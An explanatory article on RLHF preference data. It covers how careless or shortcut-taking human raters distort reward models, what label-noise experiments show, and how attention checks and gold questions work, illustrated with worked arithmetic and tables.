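# Weighting Human Feedback by Evidence of Rater Attentiveness

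## What is inattentive feedback, and where does it enter training?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person chooses the better of two answers to the same request, and many thousands of these choices are used to teach the model what people want. The training can only be as good as the choices, and some people choose without reading the answers. Weighting feedback by attentiveness means gathering evidence of who was reading, such as results on planted test questions or the time a person spent on a page, and using it to decide how much each judgment counts in training.

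The people who judge are called raters. Some work for data vendors, some are crowdworkers who pick up small paid jobs online, and some are users of the product. Feedback is inattentive when the rater answers without reading or considering the material enough to judge it. Reading only part of the text isn't always inattentive. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which presents a dataset of comparisons with a record of the words each rater's cursor passed over, notes that a rater may reasonably decide after seeing a small part of the text, for instance when one response is far too long. The same rater may also read closely in the first hour and skim by the fourth, so inattention is primarily a property of individual judgments rather than of people.

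### One comparison, from the screen to the model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. A crowdworker typed a message to the model, saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that response, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Crowdworkers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight". Each remaining comparison then consisted of only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

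These go to the reward model, a language model that developers have altered so that it outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links those numbers to human choices. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, call it the de facto standard for learning from pairwise preferences. Under it,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

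The probability is one half when the scores are equal. It rises to about 73% with a lead of 1 point and about 88% with a lead of 2 points. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices look probable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training drives down. It is an average over all N comparisons:

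L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Nothing in this sum refers to the rater, so each comparison is multiplied by the same factor, 1/N, whether the rater spent four minutes reading or four seconds. A weighted loss would also multiply each term by a number w, and the standard loss is the case where every w is 1.

Labels with equal weight in the loss can still have unequal effects on the reward model. The derivative of one label's loss term with respect to the score gap has size 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the label contradicts the model's prediction. If the model gives one response a 90% chance of winning, the derivative has size 0.1 for a label that agrees and 0.9 for a label that disagrees. A careless wrong click on an easy pair like this one therefore produces a derivative nine times as large as a correct click would.

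At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sped up collection by having raters rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons, and one distracted rater can spoil all of them together. (Their loss divides by the number of comparisons, so that each ranking counts once.)

In the last stage, which involves no raters, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data for this stage and another 369,000 written by a language model, so most of the scoring was on prompts that no rater had seen. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly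 on the pairs, most often by direct preference optimization (DPO). The problem remains with this approach. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that the losses in this family also tend to weight every pair equally, and that a vote of three to two ends up counting as much as a vote of five to zero.

Users' clicks can enter training at the same place. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Products also sometimes show users two responses side by side, though users aren't paid to read both. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces one such pair from ChatGPT, with responses so alike that a choice between them could carry little information.

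### Four explanations for one dissenting vote

Suppose five raters compare the same two responses, and four choose A while one chooses B. The fifth rater's choice could have quite different explanations.

This rater may not have read the responses and may have clicked on B because it was longer or was on the right. Such inattention replaces judgment with a shortcut, a surface feature such as length or screen position.

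Or the rater read both with care but lacked the knowledge to see that B was wrong. Raters can also have the skill but not pay attention. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts make lazy or heuristic assessments of citations. Some cases are hard to classify. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Anyone who clicked the links could have caught this, but the researchers had not expected much fact-checking, so it is hard to call it carelessness.

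The fifth rater may also like B better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, by hand. They found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of them. Differences over length alone figured in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses figured in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not rater error. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because none of their ten categories describes the rater's behavior. When one response is long and the other short, "verbosity" fits a split vote equally well whether the dissenter weighed the length or stopped reading before the end.

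Finally, a rater may have no settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a non-attitude from political survey research, where it means an answer from someone who has no opinion. They examined 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, in which the same rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange that consisted of "Hello" and an offer of help. The paper classes 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences the rater had formed on the spot.

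Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inattention alone could explain this inconsistency, and reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, items whose answers show whether the rater read them. That is a fair reply about the data as a whole, but it settles less about individual cases. They classified an answer as a non-attitude rather than a constructed preference if the text offered no plausible basis for a preference, so a bored rater entering numbers at random would have looked the same in their data as the one who judged "Hello".

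A single label gives very little evidence about why the rater chose it. If a rater who has not read the responses and a rater who has no preference between them both pick at random, each chooses B half the time, so seeing B does not change the odds between the two explanations.

Base rates make it even riskier to treat dissent as a sign of inattention. Suppose 10% of raters choose by coin flip, while the other 90% read everything and side with the majority three times in four. The coin-flippers' dissenting votes then make up 5% of all labels, and the readers' dissenting votes make up 22.5%, so about four in five dissents come from raters who read everything. Half of the coin-flippers' labels also agree with the majority, so checking for dissent would miss them. Distinguishing inattention from real disagreement requires evidence beyond the label, such as a second answer from the same person,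 a question with a known answer, or the rater's response time.

### Why people give answers that are merely good enough

Survey researchers studied this problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, Krosnick (1991) proposed that when the best possible answer to a question would take substantial mental effort, some people satisfice, meaning they give a satisfactory answer instead. In the milder form, they retrieve or combine the relevant information incompletely or with a bias. In the complete form, they skip both steps. A rater satisfices mildly by reading only the first paragraph of each response and judging by tone, and completely by always choosing the response on the left. Even honest raters may do this when a question takes more effort than they have reason to give.

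Comparisons of long responses are questions of that sort. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset from NVIDIA in which the average item has 2,638 characters of preceding conversation and 1,695 characters in each response. With two responses, that comes to about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words of English. Reading them takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, not counting time to think or look anything up. Coding tasks run longer.

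Paying raters per task makes the shortcut more attractive. The raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or 30 cents a comparison if we ignore the tutorial. At that rate, someone who spends two minutes on each comparison earns $9 an hour, and someone who spends thirty seconds earns $36. Nothing suggests that these raters rushed, and the calculation only shows the incentive a flat fee creates. Bai and colleagues hired through two platforms and found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and accounted for about 80% of it.

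Loose instructions probably make careless rating more tempting. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* observes that many collection protocols leave the criteria for a good response underspecified, expecting the reward model to learn them from the raters' choices. Some protocols do this deliberately. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), instructed 3,603 raters in five countries to judge by their individual opinion, with no external rubric. The median rater made 67 comparisons. Under such instructions, a reviewer can't point to a rule that a careless choice breaks.

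### The early agreement figures

Later work on noisy labels, including that of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, cites 2022 agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers and 72.6% (±1.5 points) among OpenAI's raters. Both rates are less reassuring than they sound, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all binary choices. Corrections for chance agreement exist for this reason.

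The numbers measure different things and come from different set-ups. Bai and colleagues based theirs on about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were a poor sample. They selected crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing and did not filter them by the quality of their choices. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test.

Attentive raters also disagree, so the 37% and 27% disagreement rates do not measure inattention. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without a screening test, and its members agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%. They also cite earlier work on summaries in which researchers, who presumably read what they were judging, agreed with each other only 73% of the time. People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters saw old pairs again after three days and made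 the same choice in 51 of 75 comparisons.

The wording of the question also affects the agreement rate. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement when crowdworkers gave one overall preference. When they answered separate questions, agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

### What is public about collection and checking

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline, and says that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers usually buy the data from vendors. A typical contract runs about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality.

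Leading developers disclose little about checks on individual judgments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, quotes a clause from the card that deals with fair pay and safe workplaces but also confirms that people hired through data work platforms still do "preference selection". According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also include user data from feedback.

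The HelpSteer3-Preference paper gives much more detail. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, managed more than 6,400 raters. Three to five raters independently judged each pair on a six-step scale and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The researchers then kept the three judgments that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those lay more than two points apart. Chance-corrected agreement among the remaining judgments is 0.89, which is very high, but removing outlying judgments raises agreement regardless of why they differed. Smaller academic studies tend to screen more directly. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

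Detecting inattention after labels have been collected requires knowing who gave each label and how long it took. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that timestamps are often available, rater identifiers may be but not reliably, and time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing. MultiPref is one of the better datasets, with 227 identifiable crowdworkers, four judgments per pair and response times. But MultiPref and HelpSteer2 at first contained only aggregated labels, and the individual judgments became public when Zhang and colleagues released them for their study of disagreement. Repeated items are even rarer. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and one other dataset because the more widely used ones hardly ever show the same output to the same rater twice.

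## How much harm do careless labels do to a reward model?

The harm depends on the way careless raters choose between responses. Suppose attentive raters pick response A over response B 80% of the time. A reward model that fits their labels exactly puts A ahead by log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 points. Now suppose only 60% of the labels come from attentive raters.

In this example, 60% of raters read both responses, and 80% of those raters prefer A. If the other raters choose at random, A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of the comparisons. A's fitted lead falls to 0.75, but the reward model still ranks A first. If the other raters always choose the longer response, and B is longer, A wins only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. The reward model then ranks B first, although most raters who read both responses prefer A.

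| How the other 40% of labels arise | A wins | Fitted lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive reading | 80% | 1.39 |
| Coin flips | 68% | 0.75 |
| Longer response, and A is longer | 88% | 1.99 |
| Longer response, and B is longer | 48% | −0.08 |

Random labels can't reverse a majority preference for response A on their own, because they split evenly between A and B. A shortcut that always picks B, such as choosing the longer response, reverses it once the share of careless labels passes 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the rate at which attentive raters choose A. That threshold is 37.5% when p is 80% but only about 17% when p is 60%, so fewer careless labels are needed to reverse close pairs. Across a whole dataset, this shortcut favors long responses whether or not they deserve to win, so the reward model learns to score longer responses higher.

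### Labels reversed at random

Researchers usually measure the harm by reversing a random share of the labels in a set of comparisons and training on the result. This imitates a dataset in which twice that share of labels were picked at random, because a random pick matches the attentive answer half the time. Reversing 20% of labels is therefore like having 40% picked at random, and reversing 50% is like having all of them picked at random.

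Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled study of this kind at Google, reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth, corrupted a set share of its choices, and trained a smaller language model on them with DPO. They then measured how often the trained model beat the same model before preference training. Below 30% wrong labels, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points lowered it by 20 to 30. Training still helped a little at 45% wrong labels, but made the model worse at 50%.

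In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels in four public datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. They concluded that reward models remain unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong, but this understates the harm, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. A model with 70% peak accuracy that kept 79% of it would be about 55% accurate, and would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

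Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities drifted towards one half as they added noise. We would expect this from the worked example, in which the gaps shrink but mostly keep their signs. On one dataset, reversing 30% of labels improved calibration, because the original model had been overconfident. The calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate, fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

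A newer experiment, in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them, which is closer to what a rater who answers at random does. The reward model trained on clean labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test. The score fell to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half and 0.532 with all. Guessing would score 0.5, so randomizing half the labels removed only about a quarter of the model's advantage over chance.

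### The choice-blindness study

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a technique from psychology to test how firmly raters hold the preferences they record. Fifty raters on Prolific each judged 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset. After four of these choices, the page that asked for a written justification showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Raters missed 91% of the swaps, noticing only 18 of 200, and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four.

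The experiment does not show that 91% of labels are careless. In 69 cases, the justification fitted the response the rater had really chosen, so the rater had read it and remembered something about it. The page showed a single response without its original label, so raters could check it only against their memory. The switch also happened after the choice, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well they had chosen.

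The study is more damaging to written justifications as a safeguard. In 42 cases, raters defended the response they had turned down, and in another 71 they wrote something that would fit any response, such as "Good response. I like it". Justifications that missed the swap were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write. (Language models sorted the justifications into these groups. Wu checked the first round by hand, but the boundaries between groups involve some judgment.)

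Wu then trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from the same dataset, with up to half of the labels reversed. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average margin by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one halved when 16% of labels were reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33%. Ordinary accuracy changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

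Halving the lead does little harm if every score shrinks by the same factor, because the rankings stay the same and a developer can compensate in reinforcement learning by relaxing the penalty for drift. Changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5.2% went from wrong to right. Many of these pairs were presumably close calls, and any two training runs would disagree on some of them.

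To test whether corrupted labels affected which responses were chosen, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained on the original labels judged the selected responses. The benefit of this selection shrank as corruption grew and disappeared at 50%. Every reward model, even the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores as the pool of candidates grew. This is inevitable because the maximum of a larger set of scores tends to be higher, but a developer watching only those scores would think the responses were steadily improving.

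### Errors with a pattern

Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many are wrong. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing them by margin. Reversing the pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, but reversing those with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it, and the smaller model then ordered 40% of test pairs differently.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who compared three kinds of noise and found that they did similar harm at the same noise rate, even though one kind fell mainly on close pairs. But their noise always left the better response more likely to win, however close the pair. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, so the labels on those pairs consistently favored the worse response. A rater's shortcut can also make labels consistently favor the worse response on close pairs.

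None of the three kinds of noise simulated raters who take shortcuts. An earlier robotics benchmark included a simulated rater who judged only the last part of each candidate, but Gao and colleagues left it out because people don't usually judge texts by their endings. Leaving out that habit was reasonable, but raters who stop after the first paragraph or judge by length are much more plausible. So the finding that the type of noise hardly matters shouldn't be extended to them.

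Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random label errors with errors that depend on response length and tend to favor shorter responses. They reversed labels in Anthropic's dataset in each of these ways, trained a model on the data with DPO, and measured how often the model's implied scores ranked the preferred response first.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy, random reversals | Accuracy, length-based reversals |
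|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels by length did more harm than reversing 40% at random. The individual figures are rough, since accuracy is higher at 20% than at 10% in both columns, but the gap between the columns is large at 10% and persists throughout. A training method built to tolerate noisy labels did better than plain DPO when 10% of labels were reversed by length, but its accuracy fell to 44.9% at 40%, which is worse than guessing.

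Real raters would probably favor longer responses, and an artificial rule is more consistent than any human habit. Still, there is good evidence that length matters in real data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that human preferences correlate with response length, including in Anthropic's dataset, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards longer responses in the labels.

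Simply removing the influence of length doesn't solve the problem. Some people prefer a long answer because they read it and found more in it. In one of the studies that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, two methods of weakening the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer response.

Random errors and shortcuts are also harder to separate in a neural network than in the worked example. Wu reversed labels at random, without regard to length, yet the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half reversed, the labels carried no information about length, but the rank correlation was 0.39, so the tendency must have come from somewhere other than the labels. One plausible explanation is that length is easy for a network to represent,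 so the network relies on it more when the signal about content weakens.

### What more data can and can't fix

Collecting more labels can offset random errors. In the worked example, coin flips cut A's lead over an even split from 30 percentage points to 18. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead equally clearly takes about (30/18)² = 2.8 times as many. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested the effect of random errors on 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. The predicted relationship between scale and performance still held, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that the relationship takes more comparisons to appear clearly because the noise has to average out first.

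With the shortcut, collecting more labels makes the problem worse. At 100 labels, a 48% share for A has a standard error of five points, so it would be indistinguishable from a tie. At 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, which puts A's share four standard errors below 50% and makes B's undeserved lead look real. No developer collects 10,000 labels on one pair, but a reward model pools evidence from all the pairs that differ in length, which has much the same effect.

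Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state this in general form. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose probability of choosing A has shifted by δ, the average probability of choosing A shifts by f × δ, regardless of the number of labels. They write about raters under stress, but the arithmetic holds for any shared habit. In one of their illustrations, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward gap moves by 0.12.

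Reinforcement learning can magnify the effect of a reward gap as small as 0.12 between two responses. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Hiring more raters may also add less information than it seems to. Suppose that 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and that judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the group shares instructions and deadlines. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Even if the correlation were zero, adding raters would not remove the shift itself.

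### When the test labels are careless too

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons that they set aside before training. The same raters labeled those comparisons, so some of the test labels are careless too. If a fraction e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model whose true accuracy is a will score a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 62%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

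Errors in the test labels also affect Wu's results. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset were wrong before the experiment began, and the test set comes from the same source. If those errors are random, they reduced a true fall of roughly 6 points to the measured 4.5. Statistical tests that compare whole sets of predictions did detect the corruption at 10%, but they need several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, and developers rarely have either.

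Shortcuts are worse, because a reward model that makes the same mistake then scores higher on the test. On the pair where B is longer, a reward model that correctly prefers A matches 48% of the test labels, and one that prefers B matches 52%. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick the wrong one, and a larger test set would make the developer more confident in that choice.

There is some evidence that standard labels are poor enough to harm training. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model's scores contradicted, which were 25% of those in Anthropic's dataset and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. Models trained with DPO on the altered labels improved more than models trained on the originals. The paper infers that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. That may well be right, although bringing labels into line with one model also removes unusual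 tastes and makes the data easier to learn.

Buying labels from a different source doesn't seem to avoid the problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran an automated error-finding tool over public preference datasets and flagged suspect labels from every kind of source it checked. Some of those labels may be unpopular rather than careless.

### Careless votes in chatbot rankings

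Public chatbot rankings offer another view of the problem because they apply the Bradley-Terry model to whole chatbots instead of single responses. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote, but they aren't paid to read the answers.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 of these votes, covering 64 models, and replaced some with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. Movement in both directions is typical of random error among closely matched models. The dataset has only about 1,700 votes per model on average, so more votes should make the ranking more stable. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many real visitors vote at random.

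Zhao and colleagues also doubt that a platform could find the careless votes afterwards. Four computer science students, chosen for their commitment and given unlimited time, rated answers to open-ended questions on five qualities such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. This is too low for a platform to identify a careless vote by its disagreement with other votes. Zhao and colleagues think careless users may be easier to detect than careless votes, by comparing how each person ranks the models overall.

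A few influential votes can determine which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough. This is a worst case, because the algorithm picks the most influential votes and ordinary carelessness does not target them. But some of those votes looked like mistakes. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, told MIT News that users had sometimes chosen the clearly worse model, and that "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

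The ranking from MT-bench, which relies on expert raters, was much sturdier: it took 83 of 2,575 judgments, about 3%, to change the leader. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the carefully written prompts are the likely reason. *Whose Gold?* (2026) gives reason for caution about that explanation. It examined MT-bench and another collection of judgments, each covering only six models, and found that raters could disagree widely on individual items while the ranking held steady. With so few models, a stable ranking mostly reflects how much the models differ in quality, and six models with large enough differences would keep their order even if many of the votes were careless.

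## Do attention checks and gold questions find the raters who are not reading?

The most direct way to find out whether raters are reading is to ask them a question that only a reader would answer correctly. Survey researchers use several kinds of attention check, and companies that buy comparisons use a similar item called a gold question. These items differ mainly in how much a person must read to pass.

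The simplest attention check is the instructed-response item, which tells people which option to choose. *Data quality in online crowdsourced surveys* gives the example "please select Moderate Difficulty". A person can pass it by reading only that line.

An instructional manipulation check hides the crucial instruction in a longer text. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced the idea with a page that looked like an ordinary question about sports. The text above the options told readers to ignore them and click on the title. Kung et al. (2018) note that these items tend to be elaborate, with long instructions, so people who read every question but skim instructions can fail.

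Bogus items are questions about something that can't be true. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* suggests asking people about eating at a fictional restaurant. This catches people who say yes to everything but misses those who say no to everything.

Comprehension questions test whether raters read the text they were just shown. After two responses about back pain, for example, one could ask which response recommended seeing a doctor. But someone has to write a new question for each comparison, and raters spend paid time answering it.

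A gold question is a task whose answer the company already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses one in which a user asks how to make an ex feel bad through social media. One response advises against it and the other lists ways to do it, and the rater must pick the safer one. Gold questions test the work that the company is paying for, and raters can't easily tell them apart from other tasks. But they also test skill, so a careful rater who lacks the relevant knowledge can fail. They also need an answer that attentive people agree on, which many comparisons don't have.

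### How much a failed check predicts

Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether people who fail a check are careless elsewhere. They asked 213 participants at New York University how much they would pay for a can of soda on a hot beach. Some read that the soda came from a fancy resort, and others that it came from a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people offer more for the resort's soda, but participants have to notice the few words naming the seller to be influenced by them.

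The check came after the soda question, and 46% of participants failed it. Those who passed offered $3.04 to the resort and $2.05 to the store. Those who failed offered $2.43 to the resort and $3.05 to the store, but their answers varied too much for this difference to be meaningful. For the same reason, the direct test of whether the two groups reacted differently to the wording was inconclusive (p = 0.125).

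The groups differed more clearly on other measures. Participants who failed finished in 153 seconds on average, against 191 for those who passed. They were also less consistent on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort, where agreeing with one item should mean disagreeing with its opposite. The correlation between the two kinds of item was −0.57 among those who passed and −0.28 among those who failed. But asking people how motivated they were is evidently a poor substitute for a check, since the two groups gave almost identical answers, 5.6 and 5.5 out of 9.

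In a second study, the check came first, and participants couldn't continue until they passed it. Of 144 people, 50 failed on the first attempt, and 35 of those passed on the second. Afterwards, the 50 who had failed at first offered $3.23 to the resort and $2.13 to the store, much like everyone else. So they could do the task properly once the check made them read.

If failing a check revealed a fixed trait, it would make sense to discard all of the rater's comparisons. If it reveals a lapse, the company has learned mostly about the comparisons made around that time, and a prompt to try again may be more useful than a rejection. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues note in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* that these checks make people more attentive and systematic in the tasks that follow. That's good for the data, but a rater's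 work just after a check may therefore be better than usual.

### Failure rates on crowdwork platforms

Failing attention checks is common even among people with good records. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that the recruitment platform Prolific tested 125 of its participants with the highest approval ratings, and only 86% passed the instructed-response items. Some of the one in seven who failed had probably just missed a line, but others may not have been reading.

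Failure rates also depend on how participants are recruited and on the setting. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* compared five sources of participants and found that those from Prolific and CloudResearch, a similar platform, passed attention checks more often than Mechanical Turk workers, Qualtrics participants, or undergraduates. In the 2009 work, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave a paper version of their check to three groups of students. The failure rate was 28.7% in a group they expected to be unmotivated and 14.0% in a similar group that filled in the forms under supervision.

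Differences in quality between platforms can outweigh differences in price. In *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), Prolific's chief executive puts the cost of one respondent who meets a strict quality threshold at $8.26 on platforms with their own panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Prolific has its own panel and paid for the study behind these figures, which used a range of behavioral measures. Still, cheap labels can plausibly end up expensive if the buyer has to throw most of them away.

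Treating every failed check as proof of a bad participant can produce absurd results. The Association for Psychological Science article reports that Webb and Tangney concluded in 2022 that less than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. Justin Sulik, a psychologist who co-wrote a reply, objected that they assumed anyone who failed an attention check was a bot, although people fail such checks at similar rates. Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform.

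### Why most rejected raters may have been reading

Suppose a company plants five two-option gold questions among each rater's comparisons and rejects anyone who misses one. A rater who clicks at random passes with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attentive rater who gets each question right 95% of the time passes with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Now suppose that 10% of raters click at random. Out of 1,000 raters, the company rejects 97 of the 100 random clickers, but also 204 of the 900 attentive raters. About two thirds of the people it rejects are attentive.

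The filter still does its job in one sense, because random clickers make up less than 0.5% of the raters who remain. The company pays for this by losing more than a fifth of its good raters. Small changes to the rule make a large difference:

| Rule | Random clickers who pass | Attentive raters who pass | Attentive share of rejected raters | Random clickers among accepted raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
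| All 5 correct | 3.1% | 77.4% | 68% | 0.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 18.8% | 97.7% | 20% | 2.1% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 98.8% | 10% | 0.6% |

Allowing two mistakes on ten gold questions removes nearly as many random clickers as the strict rule, and rejects about one attentive rater in 90 rather than one in four or five. But gold questions cost money, since the company pays for answers it already knows.

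In this example, a single mistake is very weak evidence about whether a rater is clicking at random. A random clicker gets exactly four of five questions right 16% of the time, and an attentive rater does so 20% of the time. A rater with one mistake therefore has about an 8% chance of being a random clicker, down from 10% before the test, so a rule that rejects people for one mistake removes raters who have become slightly more credible. With two mistakes, the chance is 62%.

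Some raters also read only part of the time. A rater who reads 60% of comparisons and guesses the rest gets 77% of gold questions right, and passes the strict rule 27% of the time and the ten-question rule 59% of the time. Checks are good at finding raters who never read, but they can easily miss those who read only some of the time, who may account for much of the carelessness in a dataset.

### Letting a reward model choose the gold questions

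Finding comparisons with a clear answer takes expert time, so Liu and colleagues proposed automating it. A trained reward model estimates the probability p that the first response in each pair wins. The certainty of the pair is then

c = 2 × |p − 1/2|,

which is 0 when the reward model sees a tie and 1 when it has no doubt. The company takes the pairs with the highest certainty as gold questions, ideally after human experts have looked through them. On most of the six preference datasets that the team examined, the reward model matched the recorded label on more than 90% of its most certain tenth of pairs.

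The researchers then ran an experiment on Prolific with 90 raters. Each rater was asked to choose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were checks. For 45 raters, the checks were gold questions on which a reward model scored the right answer more than 9 points higher, giving it a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that told them which response to select. Everyone received £1 and could earn another 50p by passing both checks, as stated in advance in the task description.

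Accuracy on the other seven pairs served as the measure of quality:

| Type of check | Raters who passed both | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed items | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

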